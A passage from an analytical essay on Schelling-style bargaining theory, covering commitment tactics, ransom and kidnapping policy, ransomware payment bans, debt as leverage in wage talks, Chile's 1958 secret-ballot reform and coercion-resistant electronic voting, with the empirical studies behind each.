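The first figure is larger whenever *q* is between zero and one. If B does not try, A expects 5 + 5*q* from trying and 5 from holding back. A and B should therefore each try, regardless of what the other does. If they do, both commitments take hold with probability *q*², and the treaty fails. When *q* is one half, this happens a quarter of the time and each government expects 3,750 tonnes, compared with 5,000 if both had held back. When *q* is 0.9, it happens 81% of the time and each expects only 950.

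If attempts at commitment always succeeded, A would get nothing from a B that had bound itself, whether or not A did the same. A would then have no reason to commit too, and the clash could be avoided. The same is true if A can wait to see whether B's attempt has worked. A clash is therefore most likely when both sides have to act early, before knowing whether the other has succeeded, with tactics that usually work but sometimes fail.

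Commitments may also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides that begin with incompatible demands, hold out until one side's commitment decays, and then agree. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. Negotiators whose mandates expire quickly should therefore get less lopsided deals than those whose mandates last for years.

When there are more than two parties, requiring everyone's consent adds to the danger that commitments will waste some of the possible gains. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models bargaining in which each party can declare the least it will accept, and the declaration binds with a known probability. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, and there is an efficient one only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the parties are few enough. Under majority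 rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that a party that binds itself to too large a share risks being left out of a deal the others can make without it.

### Trade talks and laboratory bargaining

Clark and colleagues looked for evidence of the Schelling conjecture in the farm dispute between the United States and the European Community (now the European Union) during the Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986–1993). In 1987 the United States proposed abolishing all farm subsidies by 2000. The Community could offer only what its most reluctant members, led by France, would accept, and that was too little for the United States to sign. At first the constraint produced only deadlock. Ministers failed to close the round in Brussels in December 1990, and another attempt failed a year later.

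In May 1992 the Community reformed its farm policy and gave more freedom to the European Commission, which negotiates on its behalf. In November the Commission used that freedom to sign the Blair House agreement, which included a 21% cut in the volume of subsidised exports. France denounced the agreement at once. A new French government, elected in March 1993 after a campaign in which farming was a central issue, reinforced the threat of a veto. That September the member states agreed to ask for a "clarification" and took closer control of the Commission.

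The Americans faced a deadline of 15 December, when Congress's guarantee of a vote without amendments would expire, and they agreed to soften the deal. A member of the US delegation later wrote that the French had achieved "a significant watering down". The case is unusually informative because the same two sides bargained over the same subsidies, first with the French veto weakened and then with it restored, and the Community got better terms the second time. The American deadline may explain some of the improvement.

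Duchesne also found some statistical evidence. He examined the 75 occasions between 1975 and 1993 when the United States used Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair, and estimated how several characteristics of the target affected the chances of different degrees of American success. With the other characteristics held at their averages, success quickly became less likely as the target's domestic constraints increased. American negotiators did much better against Japan, where a majority government faced no separate veto, than against the European Community, where many governments might object.

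The Community was also a stronger opponent in other ways. On a measure that allows for the size of each economy, the United States was about as exposed to a trade war with the Community as the Community was (a ratio of 1.03). The ratio for Japan was only 0.25, so Japan had far more to lose than the United States did. Duchesne's estimates allow for other influences, but more than a quarter of his cases involved this one bloc, which was very large and heavily constrained. His data also left out governments that gave way early. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott studied 91 Section 301 cases from 1974 to 1994 and found that American success increased over time, especially against the Community. This fits poorly with the conjecture, because the Community was gaining members during those years, and each new member was another government that might object.

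Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment in a laboratory, where 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargained in pairs over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. A proposer offered a split, and a responder accepted or refused it. If the responder refused, the proposer got 2 euros and she got nothing. Some groups played without commitments. In others, the responder could first announce the least she would take, and the computer enforced it. In a third set of groups, both players could commit themselves at the same time. A responder interested only in money should demand 10 euros when she can commit, because the proposer gets 2 euros either way.

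No responder demanded that much. On average they bound themselves to about 6.4 euros, and the most common choice was an even split. These demands were still well above the minimums that responders set privately in the groups without commitments. So responders did use the power to bind themselves, but more gently than proposers in those groups used the power to make the only offer. Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely reasons for this restraint are reciprocity and a concern that both players should have similar opportunities.

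Clashes were rare as well. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions with commitment obtained almost all of the available money, whereas pairs without it still lost some to rejected offers. When both players bind themselves to 6 euros, their demands add up to exactly the 12 euros available. The computer also enforced every commitment, which removed one of the two conditions for an unavoidable clash. The experiment therefore does not show that governments with less reliable commitments would avoid a clash.

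Two experiments that Chlaß and Miettinen review resemble diplomacy more closely. In 2001, Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy had people bargain through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. Sending a delegate helped both proposers and responders. In 2024, Chen and colleagues let responders choose how much it would cost them to back down. Proposers conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the responder's demand credible. But responders committed themselves in much the same way whether or not they knew about the proposer's own commitment, so the danger of a clash did not seem to restrain them.

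*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) opens with Schelling's remark that power and skill often count against a bargainer, but its experiment concerns voting power. Four players try to form a majority and share a prize. Three weak players might have two votes each and a strong player three or five, less than half of the total either way. If the players agree on the shares when they form the majority, the extra votes do not significantly change the strong player's chances of belonging to it.

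In another version, the players settle the shares afterwards, by a vote that requires more than two-thirds of the winning group. A strong player with three votes still needs the consent of a single weak partner. With five votes she can take everything, so weak players avoid her. Letting her announce a fair split in advance did not solve the problem, because she could not bind herself to share. The experiment supports Schelling's broader point that strength can be a disadvantage, but it does not test whether being unable to concede helps.

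### Coercive deficiency

A public agency can make itself unable to concede by deliberately spending its annual allowance so early in the year that its need for more becomes irresistibly urgent. Schelling calls this *coercive deficiency*, a term he takes from Arthur Smithies's 1955 book on the US federal budget. For example, an agency that has spent all of its $12 million by the end of September can no longer offer to get through the autumn on less. Congress has to find another $3 million or let the service close.

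Schelling extends the point to countries. A government that cannot collect taxes, control its balance of payments or unite to defend itself may receive aid that donors would refuse if it could manage its own resources. Schelling writes that when someone has lost the power to help himself, "the other interested party has no choice" but to take on the cost.

Coercive deficiency depends on how much the other party values the service. If three more months of it are worth $5 million to Congress, Congress will pay the $3 million they cost. If they are worth only $2 million, it will let the service close, and the agency will lose three months of operation. The tactic therefore works better on a patron than on a rival, who may be glad to see the service close. Congress can also reduce the stakes by releasing the money in instalments, as Schelling suggests. An agency that receives $1 million a month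 and spends it in three weeks can create an emergency of only one week, which Congress may decide to wait out.

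## Being unable to pay

An agency that has spent its allowance wants Congress to see that it has no money, because Congress will then supply some. A rich man's family would like kidnappers to believe that it cannot pay a ransom, because a kidnapper who only wants money would then have nothing to gain by taking him.

Banks and haulage firms use the idea on a small scale. Schelling mentions trucks that carry the sign "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", and says that the time lock on a bank vault serves much the same purpose. A robber may terrify the driver or the bank clerk, but neither can open the lock, and the sign on the truck makes the driver's incapacity clear.

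Poverty protects people in a similar way if they look poor, or if enough other people are poor too. Schelling notes that a kidnapper needs to be able to tell the rich from the poor in advance. Suppose one traveller in five has a family that could pay $50,000, and each kidnapping costs a gang $15,000 in equipment, guards and risk. A gang that can identify the rich makes $35,000 from each of them and leaves everyone else alone. A gang that has to choose at random expects only $10,000 in ransom from each kidnapping, so it gives up. If half the travellers could pay, the second gang would expect $25,000 and carry on, seizing many people who could not buy their freedom.

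Governments can create this kind of incapacity. During the Korean War, the US Treasury blocked the financial assets of Chinese Communists. Schelling repeats an unofficial report that the Treasury also knowingly blocked the assets of some non-Communists, to protect them from extortion through their relatives in China. Threatening the relatives made little sense if the owner could not send the money. Schelling suggests that a potential victim might have done well to lobby for heavier penalties on transferring his own funds, or even to pose for a while as a Communist sympathiser so that the Treasury would block them. Schelling gives no figures on the threats, so the example illustrates his reasoning but does not test it.

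### A fine for paying

A government can also leave people able to pay a ransom but punish them for doing so. Suppose a family would pay up to $100,000 to avoid the harm a kidnapper threatens, and the law imposes a $70,000 fine on anyone who pays a ransom. The family will pay only if the ransom and the fine together come to no more than $100,000, so the most the kidnapper can extract is $30,000.

If the kidnapping would cost the kidnapper 40, the fine deters him and the family loses nothing. If it would cost him only 10, he goes ahead and makes a profit of 20. The family then pays 30 to him and 70 to the state, so it loses the same 100 that he could have taken without the fine.

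More generally, if the threatened harm is *H*, the fine is *F* and the kidnapping costs *c*, the largest possible ransom is *H* − *F*. The fine deters the kidnapper only if *H* − *F* is less than *c*.

This assumes that the kidnapper can set the ransom. If the two sides instead settle halfway between nothing and the most the family would pay, a fine that fails to deter leaves the family worse off than no fine. The table shows both cases for a kidnapping that costs 10.

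| Fine | Ransom if the kidnapper names the price | Family's total loss | Ransom if they settle halfway | Family's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 85 | 15 | 100 | 7.5, so no kidnapping | 0 |
| 95 | 5, so no kidnapping | 0 | 2.5, so no kidnapping | 0 |

With a fine of 70, the family that settles halfway pays a smaller ransom, but with the fine it loses 85 instead of 50. If the fine had been slightly larger, the family would have lost nothing. The charge in North's lease worked the same way. Each additional dollar harmed him a little more until the charge was large enough to protect him.

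The expected fine also shrinks if families can hide their payments. If the authorities discover only half of them, a fine of 70 has an expected cost of 35, and the kidnapper can demand up to 65. If they discover one in ten, he can demand up to 93. A law that leads families to hide their payments may therefore leave ransoms almost as high as before, while the few families who are caught also pay the fine.

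Even a payment that everyone knows about may go unpunished. Schelling describes a clause in the Japanese peace treaty that gave the United States certain claims if Japan later offered another country better territorial terms. In 1956, when the Soviet Union was reportedly pressing Japan for territory, the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, publicly pointed to this clause. Japan could then say that a concession to the Soviet Union would also expose it to American claims. But Schelling points out that the clause could help Japan only if the United States was clearly ready to press its claim. A ban on ransoms is similarly weak if kidnappers expect that no prosecutor would charge parents who had just recovered their child.

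Schelling warns that a fine for giving in to blackmail may not protect the victim, even when the blackmailer cannot reduce his demand. Suppose a blackmailer threatens a harm of 100 and wants a painting that is worth 50 to its owner and 90 to him. If the fine is 70, the owner would lose 120 by handing over the painting, so he refuses. The blackmailer cannot ask for part of the painting, but he can offer to pay 21 towards the fine, which reduces the owner's loss to 99. The owner now gives in, and the blackmailer is still 69 better off. As with the factory owner's guarantee, an offer that improves one of the victim's options leaves him worse off, because without it the blackmailer would have had no reason to make the threat. Prison might protect the owner better than a fine, since the blackmailer cannot serve the sentence for him.

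If a family's assets are frozen and they can borrow only 30 from friends, the kidnapper can get no more than 30, the same as under the fine. But the family loses 30 rather than 100, because the money in the bank is still theirs when the freeze ends. However, the kidnapper may not believe that 30 is all they can raise, and may hold the hostage longer to find out. If he has misjudged them and they can raise nothing, they cannot buy the hostage's freedom.

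### Italy's asset freeze

Italy has tried to make the families of kidnap victims unable to pay ransom. A law of March 1991 required magistrates to freeze the assets of a victim and his close family, which they had previously done only at their discretion. The law also restricted kidnap insurance.

Kidnapping for ransom did almost disappear from Italy, but most of the decline came before the law. For *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) built a database of Italian kidnappings from police records and published accounts. They count 511 in the whole country between 1974 and 1984, or about 46 a year. From 1985 to 1994 there were 102, or about ten a year, and then very few. They conclude that the law was not a turning point.

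Much else changed at the same time. Drug trafficking offered the gangs safer profits. Police methods improved, convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges, and security forces killed four would-be kidnappers at Luino before they could act. Barbieri and Mete emphasise that kidnapping had become an electoral danger for the governing parties. Their study is descriptive and has no comparison group of families whose assets remained free, so it cannot rule out that the law hastened the end of a crime already in decline.

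When Cesare Casella was kidnapped in January 1988, a freeze on his relatives' bank accounts came too late to deter the gang. The gang first demanded eight billion lire (about €8 million in 2021 money) and later came down to one billion, which the family paid that August. The gang called this a first instalment and demanded two billion more. A magistrate then froze the accounts, although the law did not yet require it, but the gang already held Casella and had seen that the family could raise a billion lire. The demand rose to five billion and fell back to one billion, and an attempt to make a second payment failed. On Christmas Eve 1989, police ambushed the kidnappers at a supposed ransom handover. Casella freed himself a month later, after 743 days.

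Families whose assets magistrates had frozen often felt betrayed and also looked for secret ways to pay. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991, some from secret state funds that reached the gangs through intermediaries. They say there was more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before, though perhaps only because the media had made payments harder to hide. A gang that expected the state to pay had little reason to care whether the family could pay.

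A freeze may still have shortened the captivity of some victims. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studies 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. In the paper's model, a kidnapper decides each day whether to accept the family's current offer or wait for a better one. While he waits, he must feed and guard the hostage, who may escape or die, and the police may arrive. A freeze lowers the first offer, so he has less to lose by waiting. But it also slows the growth of later offers, so he has less to gain.

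The second effect seems to have been stronger, because kidnappings were significantly shorter after the 1991 law. The chance that police would catch the kidnappers, as Detotto and colleagues measured it, made no significant difference. The main weakness is that they studied only hostages who survived. Another 28 died, and if gangs were quicker to kill hostages whose families could not pay, those cases would be missing from the results. The finding also rests on comparing the years before and after 1991, and the gangs and the police were changing over that period too.

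An effect of the freeze on deaths would be hard to detect even with the missing cases. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) found that deaths in Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, since murder then added less to a kidnapper's sentence. The trend reversed after Italy increased the penalty for murder. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in their encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may have unintended effects on how long kidnappings last and how many hostages die.

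Critics object that such laws punish the victim instead of the criminal. Detotto and colleagues attribute this argument to Walter Block and Patrick Tinsley, who accept that a ban on ransoms may spare other people but find it hard to justify. Kidnap insurance also creates a conflict between helping victims and protecting others, because it makes families better able to pay. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* models families that dislike risk and finds that insurance benefits them as long as it does not increase the danger of kidnapping too much. Families may get this benefit without attracting kidnappers if they keep their insurance secret, whereas families that cannot pay want that to be widely known.

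### Refusing ransom to terrorists

The United States has a longstanding policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages, while several European governments have been more willing to pay. Researchers disagree about whether refusal protects a country's citizens.

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the strongest statistical case for refusing. It divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and modelled the number of kidnappings in each, allowing the underlying rate to jump at certain dates. Between 2001 and 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013 the increase was 26% to 57%. Similarly, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) found that past concessions had a stronger effect on later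 kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did. Detotto and colleagues put that earlier estimate at two or three further abductions for each concession.

The main difficulty with such estimates is that governments do not make concessions at random. A terrorist group that is becoming better organised will probably win more negotiations and also kidnap more people, even if its success in negotiations does not cause the extra kidnappings. The model's adjustment for sudden changes in the rate of kidnapping may not remove this problem.

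Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, is much more sceptical. In the 1970s he led a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that studied hostage cases in nine countries. The team found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and further kidnappings. Case studies cannot show how many Americans terrorists would have taken if Washington had paid, but they suggest why a refusal might not deter. Jenkins says kidnappers may not know about the policy, believe it, or care.

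An inability to pay would fail for each of these reasons too, and a kidnapper who wants publicity may even welcome a refusal. *Four Myths About Ransoms* gives the example of a French hostage named Gourdel. It notes that France had a reputation for paying, so his captors could probably have obtained a large sum, but they seem to have valued him more as the victim in a propaganda video.

The kidnappers' disbelief is reasonable, because the United States is able to pay and has only decided not to. In the 1980s it secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. The policy has also never prevented private parties from paying. Families of people kidnapped for ransom inside the United States routinely pay, often with help from the Federal Bureau of Investigation. European refusals have been no more reliable. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, a 2014 *New York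 Times* investigation found that most European governments denied paying ransoms but had secretly helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates collect at least $125 million.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British hostages taken since 2001. The United States and Britain refuse to pay, but their citizens were not obviously safer. New America attributes most kidnappings to general instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. But the figures do not allow for how many people from each country were living or travelling there, so they cannot show what effect the policies had. They also depend on which cases a researcher includes. *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a university press release about the work of Brandt and colleagues, gives an American total of only 84 since 2001.

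Sandler accepts in that release that Americans will be the top target "no matter what we do", but says the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid. His claim is compatible with New America's totals, since a policy can reduce kidnappings without bringing them below those of a smaller or less hated country. Brandt and colleagues' findings are also compatible with Jenkins's. It may be that concessions encourage kidnapping in general, but that an official policy of refusal has little effect of its own because kidnappers look at whether ransoms are actually paid.

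Whether one country's refusal to pay protects its own citizens also depends on whether kidnappers can recognise nationalities in advance. If they can, they can leave Americans alone and take people whose governments pay. The American policy then protects Americans but puts other travellers at greater risk. If they cannot, Americans are as likely to be taken as before. Because their government refuses to pay, American captives lower the average ransom, like the poor travellers on the road, but kidnapping remains profitable as long as enough other governments pay.

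Refusing to pay may then harm the hostages already in captivity while making others safer. New America reports that captors freed more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners kidnapped by al-Qaeda and its affiliates, but only two of the eight Americans. The difference is what one would expect if refusing to pay takes away a hostage's best chance of release, though eight is a small number and al-Qaeda may have had other reasons to treat Americans worse. Future travellers benefit only if the refusal deters later kidnappings, and that benefit does not depend on whether the refusal was fair to the hostage.

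Jenkins thinks the fate of the kidnappers matters most. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch and punish kidnappers and destroy their organisations. Arrests and a ban on payment can also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, a fine of 70 did not stop a kidnapper whose costs were 10, but it would stop him if better policing raised his expected costs to 40.

### Bans on ransomware payments

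Ransomware attackers encrypt the files on a victim's computers and offer to sell the key. In 2021 North Carolina barred its state agencies and local governments from paying attackers or communicating with them, which also takes away the attackers' means of bargaining. Florida followed in 2022 with a ban covering state agencies, counties and municipalities.

Britain already banned central government departments from paying ransoms. In July 2025, after a public consultation, the government said it planned to extend the ban to public bodies, including the National Health Service, councils and schools, and to operators of critical national infrastructure such as energy and water. Other organisations would have to tell the government before they paid. The stated purpose was to make essential services less attractive to criminals.

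The fine-for-paying calculation helps explain why these governments chose bans. An attacker who already has the software and a list of vulnerable networks may spend very little on attacking one more town hall. If the town would pay up to 100 to recover its files and the attack costs 1, a fine would have to exceed 99 to deter him. A ban that officials cannot evade reduces the ransom he can collect to zero. Officials may also be easier to bind than parents, because they spend public money that auditors can trace.

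The ban works only if it influences whom attackers target, and many attackers do not choose their targets carefully. Someone who sends the same malicious email to thousands of organisations may discover only afterwards that he has encrypted the files of a school in North Carolina. By then he has already done the damage, and the ban can only stop the school from buying the decryption key. In the kidnapping example, by contrast, the kidnapper makes his demand before he carries out the harm he threatens. An attacker who has also copied the files can threaten to publish them, and may publish them even if the school cannot pay, to frighten the next victim.

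An attacker who does choose his targets can turn to private firms or to public bodies in another state, so Florida's residents may benefit while Georgia's are harmed. A wider ban leaves fewer profitable targets, which is an argument for the British approach over separate state bans. But it also puts more essential services at risk of a long outage. A hospital that could have bought a key in two days may need weeks to rebuild its records, which harms its patients.

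Victims could pay in secret here too. A council might hire a data recovery firm that buys the key and bills the council for technical work. Hidden payments also make a ban's effect harder to measure, because a fall in reported ransoms may mean only that victims have stopped reporting them. A convincing test would compare the number of attacks, rather than payments, on public bodies before and after a ban with the number on similar bodies elsewhere.

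### Debt as a way to have less to give

Companies can make themselves less able to pay by promising their money to someone else. Schelling describes a version of this in a footnote to the 1956 essay. A firm that faces a single trading partner sells an outside investor the right to royalties on what it produces, in return for a lump sum. The royalties are so high that the firm can afford to trade only on terms that give it nearly all of the joint profit. The partner sees the contract and accepts the little that is left. The firm has already collected its gain from the investor.

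Ordinary debt can have a similar effect on wage talks. Suppose a factory will earn $10 million if its workers do not strike and nothing if they do, and the owner and the union split whatever is available evenly. Without debt, each gets $5 million. If the owner first borrows $6 million against the factory's earnings, only $4 million is left after repayment (ignoring interest), and each side gets $2 million. The owner also keeps the $6 million he borrowed, so he ends up with $8 million.

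Like the third party to the house buyer's bet, the lender could spoil the plan by agreeing to renegotiate. The union could threaten a strike that would leave the lender with nothing, and ask him to accept $3 million instead of $6 million. The owner also runs a risk that the house buyer does not. If earnings fall to $5 million, the owner cannot repay the loan even if the workers accept no share.

Matsa (2010), in *Capital Structure as a Strategic Variable*, looked for this behaviour among American companies. He used data on which firms had unionised workforces and on changes in state labour laws that made unions stronger or weaker, including right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers benefit from a union's contract without paying its dues. He found that bargaining with unions substantially influenced how much firms borrowed, and that firms borrowed more when unions were stronger,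 as the argument predicts. Changes in state law are better evidence than a simple comparison of unionised and other firms, which may differ in many ways. But states that weaken unions may adopt other business-friendly policies at the same time, and those could affect borrowing too. The study is also mainly about debt rather than wages, so it is stronger evidence that firms try to have less to give than that unions accept less as a result.

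## Being unable to promise or prove compliance

A threatener sometimes wants something that his target can deliver only later or out of sight, such as silence or a vote. The target may be safe if he cannot make a binding promise or cannot show afterwards that he obeyed. In a footnote to the 1956 essay, Schelling writes that the inability to make an enforceable promise "may protect one from an extortionate threat". His example is the compulsory secret ballot, which is a nuisance to a voter who would like to sell his vote but protects one who fears coercion.

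A promise is enforceable, as Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, only if somebody can punish a breach and can tell when one has occurred. The polling booth makes a breach impossible to detect. A gang may be perfectly able to beat up a disobedient voter, and he may swear to vote as it wishes, but it never learns what he did. (The booth would not protect a member of the "cross my heart" cult, who would keep his oath even in secret.)

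### What a provable vote is worth to the voter

Suppose that voting against his wishes would lower a voter's satisfaction by 3 units. His vote is worth 5 units to the party he dislikes. A coercer working for that party could punish him, which would lower the voter's satisfaction by 10 units and the coercer's by 1.

If the voter can prove how he voted, the coercer can threaten to punish him unless he votes for the party. The voter would rather lose 3 than 10, so he obeys. The coercer gains 5 and doesn't have to carry out the punishment, which would have lost him 1. A buyer who doesn't want to threaten anyone might instead offer the voter 4 for his vote. The voter accepts, and both come out 1 ahead.

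A voter who cannot prove how he voted can take a buyer's money and vote as he likes, so the buyer offers nothing. A coercer could still hurt him, but could not make the punishment depend on his vote, so the threat gives him no reason to change it.

| Who approaches the voter | Voter's gain if he can prove his vote | Voter's gain if he cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A coercer | −3 | 0 |
| A buyer who offers 4 | 1 | 0 |

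Let *p* be the share of coercers among the people who approach him. A provable vote gives him an average of −3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − 4*p*. This is below zero if more than one in four are coercers, in which case he prefers secrecy. If buyers paid 5, the most his vote is worth to them, that threshold would rise to two in five.

A party that can either threaten voters or buy their votes has a strong incentive to threaten, since it earns 5 from a successful threat and only 1 from a purchase. It will buy votes only if the law, its conscience or fear of retaliation keeps it from threatening. Schelling adds that there may be no limit to the violence a coercer can threaten, because the coercer does not expect to carry it out.

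The size of the threat matters when secrecy is imperfect. Suppose the coercer punishes a disobedient voter with probability *d*, and mistakenly punishes an obedient one with probability *f*. If the punishment is 10 and the voter loses 3 by obeying, the voter obeys when 10 × (*d* − *f*) is more than 3. With perfect secrecy, *d* and *f* are equal and no threat works, however large. If the coercer sometimes glimpses a ballot, so that *d* exceeds *f* by one tenth, a punishment of 10 is still too small, but a punishment of 40 is enough. Secrecy also protects voters only if they believe in it. A party boss who falsely claims to have cameras in the booths may get as much obedience as one who has them.

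A buyer who cannot observe votes may pay for something he can observe. Schelling suggests that he might pay the voter if the buyer's side wins the election. But if the voter has only one chance in a thousand of deciding the result, a prize of 100 for victory gives him an incentive worth 0.1, far less than the 3 he would lose. A very small polling station is more dangerous, because each vote can matter much more. If a coercer threatens to punish all ten voters at a station unless the count is unanimous, anyone who expects the other nine to obey knows that his own vote will decide whether he is punished.

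### Why secrecy has to be compulsory

If secrecy were optional, the coercer could demand to see the ballot. If the voter refused, the coercer would know and could punish him, so the voter would again have to choose between a loss of 3 and a loss of 10. This is why Schelling stresses that the voter must vote in secret whether he wants to or not.

Optional secrecy can expose voters even if nobody demands to see their ballots. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants, and 60 of them support his candidate and gladly show him their ballots. He can then guess how the other 40 voted. If the law forbids tenants to show their ballots, the 60 lose very little and the 40 gain a great deal.

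Many ballots have been secret only in name. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) gives several examples. In nineteenth-century Germany, parties often printed their own ballots, and a poor man might be able to get only the squire's. In France, ballots differed subtly in thickness, colour and size until 1913, so officials could work out how a man had voted and tell the local notables, who were often his landlords or employers.

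### Chile's ballot reform of 1958

Chilean parties also issued their own ballots until 1958, so a man who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. Landlords took advantage of this by going with their workers to the polls. Only literate people could vote, so landlords first taught the workers to sign their names and registered them. Many of these workers were *inquilinos*, permanent labourers who lived on the estate. They were free to leave, but most had better conditions than they could find elsewhere, and the landlord could evict them.

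In Baland and Robinson's model of the landlords' power, a landlord cannot see how hard a labourer works, so he pays more than the man could earn elsewhere and dismisses him if output is low. The labourer therefore has something to lose, and the landlord can make the job depend on his vote as well. If the vote is valuable enough, the landlord gains by controlling it whenever the labourer values his surplus from the job more than voting as he wishes. In terms of the earlier example, dismissal is the punishment of 10 and voting against his beliefs is the loss of 3.

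A law of 31 May 1958 introduced a single official ballot that listed all the parties. The model predicts that right-wing parties, which the landlords favoured, should then have lost votes, particularly where there were many *inquilinos*. To test this, Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary election of 1957 with those of 1961 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 communes, the smallest administrative units. Before the reform, the right was much stronger in communes where such relations between landlord and worker were more common, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

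This is good evidence that landlords had been controlling votes, because a national swing against the right would not by itself have removed the difference between communes. However, in 1958 the government also lifted its ban on the Communist Party, and another law restricted electoral pacts. The Christian Democrats, founded in 1957, appealed strongly to rural voters and won the presidency in 1964. They might have won over many *inquilinos* under the old system too, although landlords would have had the means to prevent this. The study compares places rather than individuals, so it cannot show how any particular labourer changed his vote.

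Land prices provide a separate test. If a landlord can sell his workers' votes to a party, or exchange them for favours, his estate is worth more than its crops. According to a later study by Baland and Robinson, summarised in *Land and Politics*, the reform reduced land prices by about 26% in areas where the *inquilino* system predominated. Some of that fall may instead reflect buyers' fear that the newly free voters would elect a government that would break up large estates, but under either explanation buyers expected landlords to lose power.

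The reform may also have hurt the workers. In the model, a labourer's vote is part of what makes him worth employing, so a landlord who can no longer use it wants fewer labourers. But *How does vote buying shape the economy* uses the Chilean evidence to reject the optimism of the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock about a trade in votes. It concludes that electoral corruption has large effects on the organisation of the economy and the efficiency of public policy.

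### The case for open voting

Brennan and Pettit argue in *Unveiling the Vote* that secrecy makes people vote less responsibly. In a large electorate, one vote almost never changes the result, so a voter loses nothing by following a whim or a prejudice. If his friends and colleagues might learn how he voted, he would want to be able to defend his choice. Self-interest would hardly be a defense, so he would have to think about what was good for the country.

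Brennan and Pettit's proposal is fairly mild. Several voters would enter the polling station together and go to different booths for different candidates, and nobody would keep a list. Like Schelling, they would give the voter no choice about secrecy, but they want to prevent him from hiding his vote. They draw on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who once supported the secret ballot. By about 1860 Mill had come to think that the voter's own selfishness was a greater danger than pressure from landlords and employers.

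Brennan and Pettit accept that bribery and threats could defeat their plan, but they doubt that either would be common in a modern Western democracy, partly because a party would have to bribe too many people. This reason is more convincing for bribes than for threats. Buying 10,000 votes at 4 each costs 40,000, whereas a coercer who threatens 10,000 voters pays almost nothing if they all obey.

They also rely on the law, public disapproval, and organisations such as unions that can stand up to employers. Rural Chile lacked some of these protections before 1958. The country's political settlement included a ban on agricultural unions, and the police often helped repress farm workers. Brennan and Pettit concede that a society that cannot end intimidation probably needs the secret ballot, and give Northern Ireland, then still in violent conflict, as an example.

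The benefits of open voting are also uncertain. Brennan and Pettit derive them from assumptions about what motivates people, and do not compare open elections with secret ones. They cite American research in which voters responded more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances. Voters therefore seem to consider the public interest to some extent even when they vote in secret.

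### Voting by post and over the internet

A postal voter has no booth, so an employer or a relative can watch her fill in the ballot, or take the blank paper and fill it in himself. She may be able to find some privacy, but because secrecy is then optional again, he can punish her for insisting on it. In *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei consider coercion especially difficult to prevent when people vote remotely, by post or online.

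Internet voting can also let one coercer check many votes from a distance. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, by Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, describes a common design in which each voter encrypts her choice, signs it with a private digital key, and posts it on a public board, which makes the count easier to verify. A group of servers called a mix network then shuffles and decrypts the votes so that nobody can connect a decrypted vote with a voter. But the board can still give a coercer proof that a voter obeyed him, because he can give her a vote he has encrypted himself and check that it appears there under her signature.

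Cryptographers therefore look for systems with *receipt-freeness*, which means that a voter cannot prove to an attacker how she voted, even if she wants to. This blocks the simple demand to vote for a particular candidate. Juels and colleagues point out that it still leaves the attacker at least three other demands:

- He can make her submit a random ballot. If 80 out of 100 coerced voters support his opponent and 20 support his own candidate, random votes between the two turn a deficit of 60 into an expected tie.
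- He can order her not to vote, and check whether the system has recorded a ballot from her.
- He can make her hand over her private key, and then vote in her place.

They call a system *coercion-resistant* if the attacker cannot tell whether a voter has complied with any of these demands. Jamroga and Tabatabaei express the same idea from the voter's side, saying that she must always be able to vote as she intends while appearing to obey.

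Juels and colleagues propose a scheme that lets her do this with a false credential. When she registers, she receives a secret code. If a coercer demands it, she gives him a made-up code and later votes with the real one. Each ballot contains an encrypted code, which the officials compare with an encrypted list of valid codes without learning whose it is. They discard ballots with false codes, but the coercer cannot tell whether his was among them.

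But he can see how many ballots had false codes. If he had coerced only one voter and the officials reported exactly one false code, he might conclude that she had tricked him. Other people therefore have to submit some ballots with false codes as cover. The scheme also cannot allow write-in votes, because a coercer could demand a particular string of random letters and look for it in the results.

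The voter is protected only if she can also register without interference and send her vote anonymously, and if most of the officials who count the votes are honest. She also needs some time alone, since a coercer who watched her from registration until the polls closed could see whether she used another code. The officials' work grows with the square of the number of voters, so Juels and colleagues considered the scheme practical only for small elections.

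An effective system also needs publicity. Jamroga and Tabatabaei model an election authority that pays for protection and a coercer who decides how many voters to pressure. Their analysis suggests that society does better if the authority announces and commits to its level of protection. A coercer who knows in advance that it would cost him more than the election is worth to him has no reason to begin.

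### Two negotiations that are harmless apart

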